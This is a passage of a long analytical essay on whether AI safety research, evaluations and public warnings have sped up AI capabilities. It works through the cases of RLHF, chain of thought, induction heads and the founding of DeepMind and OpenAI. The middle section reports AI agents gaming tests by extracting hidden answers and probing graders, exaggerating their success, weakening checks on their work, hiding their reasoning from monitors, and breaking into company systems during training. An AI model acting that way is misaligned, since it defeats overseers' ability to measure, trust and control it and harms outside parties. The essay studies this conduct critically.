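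METR moved towards Christiano's position. In March 2024 it published detailed guidelines for getting the best performance out of a model in a test, along with some basic agents to start from. The guidelines list dozens of ways that agents fail and sort them by how easy they are to fix. For example, an agent that submits its answer without checking it may only need a reminder and a count of how much text it can still produce. METR also open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a massive scale, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

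### Asking 47 people first

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI, faced a similar decision in 2023. She wanted to fund benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring what agents can do) and other studies of the real-world effects of language models. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits were larger. As a check against the unilateralist's curse, she consulted 47 experienced people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

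*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports 30 responses. Eleven respondents were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody was firmly against it. Their first instincts were less favourable, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Most said they had formed their own view rather than deferring to others.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been on the positive side. The choice of the 47 matters more than the missing replies, because Cotra picked them herself. She did try to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI, and she asked respondents whether she had left out any school of thought. She also told them that she wanted to launch the programme, and linked to her own summary of its risks and benefits.

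The survey wasn't anonymous either. One critic thought an independent party should have run it, since Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field. A researcher who hoped for a grant might hesitate to tell her that her plan was harmful. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, one of the respondents, and that ARC Evals therefore could not apply for the money. The survey is good evidence that many senior people were comfortable with the plan, but weaker evidence about how many objected.

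Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that people probably need to see what AI systems can do, but thought evaluations might miss the real problems and give false reassurance. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once an evaluation revealed a dangerous capability. He expected developers either to train their models until the warning signs disappeared, or to realise they were in serious trouble and slow down drastically. If so, he would rather put the effort into strict limits on capabilities straight away.

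Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned in favour of the programme but worried that it might pay for agents as well as measurements. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million on training language models in a large variety of games, but probably good to pay for training runs costing less than $1 million.

### Did a grant pay for an agent?

The slides for Open Philanthropy's launch event, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, list projects to build more capable agents as out of scope. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks whose hardest tasks would take a human expert at least several hours. It justified the programme by pointing out that almost no existing benchmark measured progress towards the most extreme capabilities.

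In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July, defun (2024) complained that at least two AI safety grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig. Neubig had also co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software.

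The grant description doesn't support one commenter's conclusion that the second grant directly funded OpenDevin. The money went to the university for a benchmark, and All Hands AI was a separate organisation. But the same person led both projects, and what his team learned from designing the tests could easily have helped it improve the agent. Open Philanthropy had expected some overlap. At the launch event, Max Nadeau said researchers would have to put some effort into making a capable agent to show what existing models could do, although he expected most of the work to be measurement.

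The benchmarks could also have sped up agent development without any of the money reaching a company, since builders like to have a score to improve. One person who replied to defun acknowledged this, but thought that without these benchmarks builders would have used others of similar quality, while the public would have had no good way to see what was happening. That seems right for the first year or two of a field in which many groups were already making benchmarks, but it would be less convincing for a test of an ability nobody had thought to measure.

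### Readable steps or end-to-end training?

Christiano's claim that agents were fairly safe depended on what kind of agents people would build. Habryka doubted it as soon as the post appeared. He wrote that Auto-GPT did not actually work, and that splitting a task into smaller ones rarely helped current models more than a well-written prompt did. He expected companies to rely instead on end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks in complicated environments and developers reward the final result without having to specify the steps in between. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop, because such agents would be hard to inspect and align. He still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

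In an exchange under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano expected end-to-end training to make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked, while Habryka expected it to make a big difference. Habryka thought that if OpenAI wanted a good agent, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and add only a little scaffolding. Christiano thought the gap between a model's instant answers and its performance with written reasoning and tools would keep growing. He gave a 50% chance that handing parts of a task to separate copies of a model would obviously help about as much as chain of thought. He also expected models trained end to end to keep using reasoning steps that people could at least superficially follow.

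Habryka was right about the training, as by 2026 reinforcement learning on whole tasks was a normal way to make agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained coding agents that kept finding ways around the restrictions on cheating, and how OpenAI's models broke into an internal company system during training. Scaffolding can still be very simple. METR tests new models with a basic loop of reasoning and acting, much like the one ARC Evals used in 2023.

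Christiano was right that the steps would stay fairly readable. Modern agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and they use browsers and command lines designed for people. In a benchmark Rogero cites, agents wrote out their reasons in 72% of the episodes in which they cheated. But the reasoning is becoming stranger. In the interview *The most important graph in AI right now*, METR's Beth Barnes discussed examples of ungrammatical reasoning from a model that normally wrote perfect English. She didn't think the reasoning was strange enough yet to hide a long plan to deceive people, but she thought models were moving in that direction.

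There is less evidence about splitting up tasks. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one test by itself and 91.9 in a mode that gives parts of the work to other agents. That 3.1-point gain is much larger than the model's 0.8-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But both models score almost 90, which leaves little room for improvement, so the test can't settle whether Christiano's even odds were about right.

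### Cheating came early

In his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that language-model agents now seemed able to reach "human-level usefulness" before any serious reward hacking appeared. But reward hacking was already evident in 2025. Rogero reproduces results from that year in which METR gave a model one task with several different wordings. The model cheated in 80% of its attempts with the original wording. When METR added a request not to reward hack, the rate fell only to 70%. When METR asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95% of its attempts.

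By 2026 agents could do long, valuable work, and their cheating had become more elaborate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same scaffolding. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its practice submissions to find out which tests it would have to pass.

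The cheating also made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated the runs with cheating:

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
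| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Christiano had assumed that evaluators could, if they chose, tell the public what agents can do, but evaluators may not know what an agent can do when it cheats this much.

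The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating did cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for cybersecurity tasks, based on 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The differences between the three GPT models are small enough to be due to chance, so the newer ones were not clearly better or worse. Asking the models about their cheating helped little, because AISI found that they described it as wrong less than half the time. It also found that they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

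Rogero also cites evidence that agents cheat outside tests. In an analysis of real coding sessions, nearly 2% contained severe cases of agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work. In a serious case of reward hacking in July 2026, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on a test attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other victims.

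Christiano's reasoning has held up better than his forecast. He argued that an agent would have little reason to hack its reward if nobody trained it towards a measurable target. Companies then trained agents towards measurable targets, such as passing a set of software tests, and the agents learned to hack them. One of the studies in Rogero's review associates reinforcement learning with higher rates of reward hacking. It can't be the only cause, because models trained in other ways also learn shortcuts. For example, a model trained to recognise pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Findings also differ on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI thinks the details of training matter as well as raw capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

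He was less successful in arguing that readable steps would keep agents within acceptable limits. Agents now write that they are going to cheat and then do so. Readable reasoning helps people catch them afterwards, but only if companies don't train models to make it look innocent. OpenAI has avoided such training, and METR praised it for this. When developers reward models for passing a check on their reasoning, the models can learn to hide what they are doing and keep cheating.

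This weakens the case for being relaxed about better agents. An improvement in 2023 could have been roughly neutral because of the overhang, and Christiano saw the safety of agents as a further reason to favour it. Agents trained end to end have mostly lost that safety advantage. Companies also now invest heavily in agents, so speeding up progress by a day now probably slows later progress by less than half a day.

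The case for publishing measurements has grown stronger, because outsiders now have more to worry about and could not easily have discovered it themselves. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly by reading the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI had let it see. METR thought such obvious misbehaviour was reassuring in one way, since a company that notices and reports cheating would probably notice worse things too. It would be more worried if a future model seemed to behave much better, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

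Soares's doubt about what people would do with such information also looks reasonable. By Rogero's account, OpenAI's models had been exploiting the internal company system for over two months when it crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI then discovered this, took away the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after.

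## Do safety researchers' ideas make AI more capable?

Christiano could favour openness about language-model agents partly because he thought that safety researchers' publications add very little to the speed of AI progress. MIRI and Conjecture withheld research because they thought a single result might add a lot. Past cases offer some evidence about who is right, and three questions help in judging each one:

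- Did the people who build AI use the idea?
- Did they get it from safety work?
- Would they soon have had it anyway?

A safety researcher's idea sped up AI only if AI developers used it, got it from safety work, and would otherwise have gone without it for some time. If a company would have found the idea on its own six months later, publishing it brought AI forward by at most six months, and usually by far less, because progress also depends on chips, money and many other ideas.

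### Human feedback

AI developers widely use a safety researcher's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. A company can use this to make a model helpful or polite without defining either word.

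*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), which Christiano published two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, recounts the method's history and defends his part in it. He first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected the basic version to have problems, since people often can't judge the consequences of an action and an AI might behave well only until it had a chance not to. He wanted researchers to work on remedies, but before 2017 most of those he talked to thought that learning from expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it later.

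Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and considered a demonstration with simulated feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing, and the first project was surprisingly successful. A trial with language models that year did not look promising. Geoffrey Irving then built up a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led the work to add it to them. ChatGPT also used RLHF, and a commenter quoted an estimate from Reuters that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

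RLHF came out of safety work and AI developers used it, but people dispute how much it contributed to AI capabilities. Christiano's "wild" guess was that everything he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought RLHF did little for companies' profits, because they could get almost the same result by training a model to imitate good answers.

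One critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from GPT-3 almost only in RLHF. The critic thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for ordinary people to use, when few of them realised how good language models had become. He expected them to find out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

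As Christiano and the critic argued, their views turned out to be closer than they had sounded. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated a delay of 8 to 16 weeks, partly because much of the money that ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards AGI. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so RLHF would account for at least four to eight of those weeks.

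Christiano was generally suspicious of large estimates of how much any one thing affects AI investment. Many things affect it, such as Google's decisions, the existence of OpenAI and the surprising success of transformers. He thought that if each mattered as much as people claimed, together they would explain far more variation than there is. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as came up in the discussion, the total variation from independent causes comes from adding their variances rather than their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

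### How replaceable was RLHF?

Some evidence comes from models that OpenAI and Microsoft trained in other ways. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned to imitate answers that people had rated highly, while text-davinci-003 went through full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But the two models may have learned from different text, and text-davinci-002 also depended on human ratings, so these comparisons probably miss part of what human feedback contributed.

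In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano's critic called the chatbot "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal. Because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. A third suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent its bad ones. This would explain why ordinary tests showed a small difference while a company worried about scandal might see a large one.

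Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He noted that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and argued that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and that the only other company with a similar system was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. A team with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence. But companies had little reason to assemble such a team before language models were good enough to sell, so the lack of one before 2022 doesn't show that they would have taken many years to develop RLHF.

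A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that this defence also undermines the benefits, because if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." His team had worked on RLHF before it was worth much commercially, so that alignment researchers could start early on harder problems. They could study how RLHF fails only once somebody had built it, and more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques.

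The head start was less useful than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models much smaller than GPT-3, but his estimate of the size needed was off by a factor of about a hundred. He conceded that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He also thought the best argument that safety-minded people had caused harm was about their help in training language models, not about RLHF itself.

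The two participants' estimates range from a few days to a couple of months or more, and neither is based on a measurement. Even the higher figures are far too small for one publication to decide when AGI arrives. They are still large for one method, and if the critic is right, a field that produced a dozen like it could bring AGI forward by a year or two.

### Chain of thought

A language model that answers a long multiplication in one go has nowhere to store its intermediate results. If it writes out the steps, the text serves as its working memory, and each step is easier than the whole problem. Gwern illustrates the benefit in *NN Inner Monologue* with a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the whole problem about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% raises the overall success rate to 95%.

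In July 2020, people playing with GPT-3 found that it usually failed at simple arithmetic but could get the right answer if they had a fictional character work through the problem in dialogue. Some had early access through OpenAI, and others were using AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered the trick. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano reports that it appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had talked about it before they trained the model.

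Safety researchers also had the idea of getting models to reason in steps. In 2016 Christiano described a scheme in which models trained with human feedback would solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and dividing up tasks. One of the early demonstrations with GPT-3 was a LessWrong post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. Its title refers to amplification, Christiano's proposal for making a stronger system out of many uses of a weaker one. Christiano worked at OpenAI and may well have influenced the discussions there. But people playing a fantasy game thought of asking a character to show its working without relying on alignment theory.

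AI developers have made great use of the idea. By 2023, according to Gwern, it was standard to train models on their own step-by-step reasoning, and this led to large gains. Companies then developed "reasoning models", which they train specially for problems that need it. These models were still new in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that one from OpenAI solved a famous open mathematical problem in a single attempt in May 2026. An alignment researcher who noticed the idea in the summer of 2020 and kept it secret would have delayed this progress very little, if at all.

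The effect of promoting chain-of-thought reasoning is less clear. Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, notes that 19 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the paper that named the technique. He takes this as a warning that a public model can be much more capable than anyone thinks. For a researcher with an insight, the delay also suggests that AI developers may take a long time to exploit an idea that is already public.

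Christiano attributes the delay to few people having access to GPT-3 and the trick not yet working very well. Gwern similarly reports that it seems to help only models with more than about 80 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and there were hardly any of those in 2020. If that was the obstacle, more publicity would not have helped. But if companies had overlooked the trick, a well-known researcher who campaigned for it might have saved them a year. So even when secrecy is pointless because others will discover an idea independently, promoting the idea can still do harm by speeding up its use.

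### Induction heads and the hippos

In 2022, interpretability researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Harry Potter once, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". The researchers argued that this ability accounts for most of what transformers learn from the text they are processing.

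Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the finding to design an alternative to the transformer. Transformers rely on attention, which compares each word with all the others, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead update a running summary as they process text, so their computation grows almost in proportion to the length, but they were worse at predicting language.

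To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small models on two toy tasks. In the first, which came from research on induction heads, the model reads a string of symbols and has to recall the one that followed a special marker. In the second, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and should answer "2". Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event, or compare words in different places. Their new design, H3, has one component that holds the most recent words, another that stores a word for a long time, and a multiplication step that compares them.

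They then trained larger versions on web pages. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Marker task | Pairs task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
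| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | (all its layers use attention) |

The toy tasks clearly tested something that matters, because a design that solved them nearly matched the transformer. But interpretability deserves only part of the credit. The pairs task dates from 2016, and Fu and colleagues took the multiplication step from an existing form of attention that needs less compute. In their most striking result, H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by a full point. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the marker task badly, also beat it by 0.8 points when given two attention layers. Most of the improvement over the transformer therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer, which doesn't require knowing about induction heads.

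In September 2023, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 and a successor called Hyena as real examples of interpretability research advancing capabilities, a danger that had until then seemed theoretical. Its author still doubted that either would bring AGI forward by much or become the leading design. One reply was that other researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances too, but none of those advances had contributed to the best models.

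That judgment was a little early. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao used the marker task to test a better state space model. After training on sequences of 256 symbols, the model solved the task perfectly on sequences of up to a million. Companies including AI21 Labs and IBM have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. *Geometric SSM* (2025) introduced a harder version of the task with a marker several symbols long.

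Anthropic's research gave builders a quick and useful test. They could have used the pairs task, which exposes the same weakness, but the older models did much less badly on it, so the problem would have been easier to miss. The test seems to have sped up the development of one family of designs modestly at most.

### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

H3 helped start a debate about whether researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's calculations piece by piece. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) found two capability papers whose authors confirmed that work on induction heads was a core motivation. It concluded that mechanistic interpretability had otherwise led to very few advances. It recommended showing risky findings to a small trusted circle first and publishing everything else widely.

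The simplest argument for publishing interpretability research is that very few people work on interpretability and a great many work on capabilities, so publication can speed up interpretability considerably while adding little to capabilities. Stephen Casper also observed that techniques for making networks easier to understand usually make them perform slightly worse. Neel Nanda thought researchers should worry more about choosing the right projects than about whether to publish them. He wanted beginners to stop agonising, since an unmentored first project is very unlikely to advance capabilities by accident.

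One contributor thought interpretability had been harmless only because it did not work yet. This person wanted to understand a language model well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand instead of training one. Anyone who understood that much could probably build far better models. The contributor doubted that research on neural networks divides neatly into work that makes them powerful and work that aims them at a goal, and compared it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

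The best reason not to rely on the record so far is that researchers would get the safety and capability benefits at the same time, when the tools finally work, so a long harmless period is little evidence of what follows. The post makes a similar point about rare successes, arguing that a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm should not assume that a major one will be safe.

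There is already evidence from outside safety research that understanding models can help improve them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Much of that study was informal analysis and experiment rather than the structured methods typical of interpretability. This evidence supports the general claim that builders benefit from understanding their models, but it doesn't show that they depend on safety researchers for that understanding.

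Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with outsiders. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* quoted a reply by the writer 1a3orn to people who favour secrecy. 1a3orn argued that they imagine interpretability as a theory that somebody will complete with one great insight. Interpretability is also a set of tools, 1a3orn said, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with cars and machine learning software. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models.

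Others proposed choosing safer research topics. One commenter on the H3 case study thought Anthropic's broad exploration of transformers would mostly produce insights useful for capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people are working on it. Researchers who studied only how a model represents values would find less of general use. Another commenter replied that narrow research can't reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Still, researchers who already know which problem they want to solve give up little by working narrowly, and they can publish freely.

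### Theory that builders ignored

MIRI's published theory has contributed nothing to AI capabilities that anyone has noticed. Nate Soares observed in 2018 that AI builders had ignored both functional decision theory (a theory of how to make choices when others may be able to predict them) and logical induction.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Soares was writing only two years after MIRI published logical induction, and the effects that worried him could take much longer to appear. MIRI also published the results it considered safe, so any ideas that could have helped AI developers were more likely to be among those it withheld.

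### What makes an idea travel

| Idea | Did builders use it? | Did it come from safety work? | Would they soon have had it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes, very widely | Yes | Probably, though perhaps not for years |
| Chain of thought | Yes, very widely | Mostly not | Yes, several groups found it |
| Induction-head task | Yes, for one family of designs | Partly | Perhaps, with an older task |
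| MIRI's published theory | No | – | – |

Methods with working code or measured results seem to reach builders, while abstract theory mostly does not. RLHF is particularly good evidence for this because the same idea existed first as theory and then as a working method. Christiano described it in 2015, but companies took it up only after he and his colleagues had made it work. His 2016 description of models that reason in steps had no visible effect on builders either. But by the time he and his colleagues demonstrated RLHF, he was at a company with engineers and computers, and language models were getting much better. Either change might explain why companies adopted RLHF when they did.

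Chain of thought fits the pattern less well, since it spread through examples that people posted online, without any code. Essays can also influence progress. In the debate about publishing interpretability research, one participant had talked to several deep learning researchers who named Gwern as an influence, though Gwern did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities. Another participant doubted that Gwern's writing explained even 0.1% of the variation in progress, but accepted that hardly any individual's work explains that much.

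How easily a developer can test an idea seems to matter more than whether it comes with code. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try chain of thought in a minute. The marker task ran on a two-layer network with a vocabulary of 20 symbols. RLHF was expensive to try, so it mattered a lot that somebody paid for the first convincing demonstration. Nobody knew of an experiment that would show whether logical induction could improve a product.

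The same standard helps with ideas about future systems. A company can test a new kind of memory for language-model agents in an afternoon, but it can't properly test a theory of how compassion arises in a brain-like AGI until somebody has built the accompanying learning algorithm. The theory may eventually be very valuable, but for now builders have little reason to pick it out from the many others in the literature.

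### When AI does the research

Abstract safety theory used to seem unlikely to make AI more capable. AI developers ignored most of it because turning a theory into an experiment would have taken weeks, and the experiment would probably have failed. This is less reassuring now that AI systems produce research ideas in large numbers and can write the code to test them. An AI agent can read a theory, try several interpretations on small models and report the results for very little money. Developers could then routinely test ideas from posts that engineers would once have ignored.

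AI agents make it more likely that somebody else will find an idea that a safety researcher doesn't publish. When many people got access to GPT-3 at once, several found chain of thought within two months. Large teams of agents that study the same models and read the same papers should rediscover obvious ideas even faster, so withholding such an idea will usually delay its discovery by less than it did before.

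The loss is smaller than it seems if AI speeds up everything else too. Suppose a company would once have needed two years to find an idea, and research now goes four times as fast. The company finds it in six months, but those six months contain as much progress as two years did before. Keeping the idea secret therefore allows just as much preparation, provided that safety research has also become four times as fast. If safety research has sped up less, secrecy allows less preparation.

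How much a hint is worth also depends on whether builders are short of ideas or short of tests. Suppose that exactly one of many equally promising ideas works, and a company tests them in random order. On average it has to try half of them. Now suppose a trusted researcher's hint narrows the list to 20:

| | Ideas to test | Tests per month | Average wait without the hint | Average wait with the hint |
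|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the research | 1,000 | 50 | 10 months | 6 days |
| AI adds ideas but not tests | 10,000 | 50 | 100 months | 6 days |
| AI adds ideas and runs tests | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 month | under 2 hours |

The numbers are invented, and no company would work through its list at random, but the example shows how an insight can lose or gain value as ideas become plentiful. If tests are cheap, the company soon finds the answer without help. If tests remain expensive, a long list of plausible ideas is of little use, and a reliable opinion about where to start becomes more valuable. Conjecture feared giving away this kind of opinion when it told staff not to reveal which published techniques they were using.

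AI agents can run experiments on small models cheaply, but full-size training runs remain expensive because they need a great many chips for a long time. Many improvements that help a small model also disappear in a large one. Builders will therefore still want to know what works at full size. Independent alignment researchers seldom have this information, so most of their insights have probably become less dangerous. Safety researchers at large AI companies often have it, and one of them could save a competitor an expensive experiment by mentioning that a certain method still worked in a large model.

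An insight that requires a new concept might be another exception. Some people who follow AI mathematics think AI proofs have mostly combined existing ideas, because experts with the right background can understand them at once. Others dispute this. If AI is still worse at inventing concepts than at combining them, agents may not soon rediscover a researcher's unfamiliar theory of intelligence, so the researcher has more reason to be careful with it than with a clever improvement to current methods.

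AI also lets more people use an insight. In the 2023 discussion of RLHF, a commenter doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment work easier, because an automatic generator and checker of ideas would also be "useful for reckless people." In 2017, a well-funded company and a skilled team were needed to turn RLHF from a proposal into a working method. A small group with capable agents can now attempt that kind of work, so researchers deciding whether to publish have to consider many more potential builders than a few large companies.

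## Have public warnings drawn people and money into building AGI?

A safety researcher may speed up AI just by persuading ambitious people that AGI is possible and would be immensely powerful. Critics of the field say this happened twice, when warnings from Yudkowsky and others helped bring about DeepMind and then OpenAI. Neither company built anything Yudkowsky had designed, so the criticism is only that the warnings made AGI an attractive goal. Whether the warnings also steered builders towards particular designs is a separate question, with different evidence.

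### How DeepMind found its first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis already wanted to build AGI. Mallaby (2026), whose history *The Infinity Machine* draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, treats his doctorate in neuroscience as a step towards that goal.

Legg was closer to the people who worried about AI. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey credits Yudkowsky with inspiring Legg. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Mallaby says that a talk Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind." In the talk, Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030, because algorithms were improving, computers were getting faster and more data was going online. Towards the end, he said superintelligence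 would be threatening and might do things people could not control. When somebody in the audience asked for a remedy, Legg giggled and repeated the question.

The talk contained a forecast as well as a warning, and a listener who wanted to build AGI could have acted on the forecast alone. Similarly, people Yudkowsky inspired early on may have been responding to his enthusiasm rather than to any warning. By Hagey's account, he started out wanting to bring about superhuman AI sooner and only later became convinced that it would be a disaster.

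The founders needed money, but few investors cared about AI in 2010. The closest Hassabis had to a serious backer was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought of AGI as finding God's algorithm. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's history on the blog Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who also funded Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time.

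Several independent accounts agree about the introduction, so it is the best-established link between Yudkowsky and the founding of an AI company. But there is little sign that fear of AI persuaded Thiel to invest. Hagey stresses Thiel's belief that technology had stagnated. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who wanted careful people to reach AGI first would have had more reason to invest once rivals appeared. Yudkowsky's warnings still contributed by helping to create a community where someone who wanted to build AGI could meet someone rich enough to fund it.

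Elon Musk's investment is a clearer case of a warning that attracted money. About two years after the Thiel meeting, Musk told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis, who was building AGI himself, replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk hadn't considered that, and he soon bought a stake in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

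Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also pays for AI safety research, invested in two later rounds through his fund and ended up with about 1% of the company.

These sums were small compared with the $650 million Google paid for DeepMind in 2014, which was nearly 300 times Thiel's first investment. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, became interested after seeing DeepMind's system play Atari games. *Book review* adds that Musk may have helped by bragging to Page about his stake. If so, fear of AI contributed indirectly to the sale, alongside the Atari demonstration.

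### OpenAI's founding emails

The evidence about OpenAI is better, because Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies made many of the founders' emails public. A LessWrong user collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had read the warnings. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a follow-up post about regulation, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director.

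On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the new lab's mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and suggested holding back a letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way.

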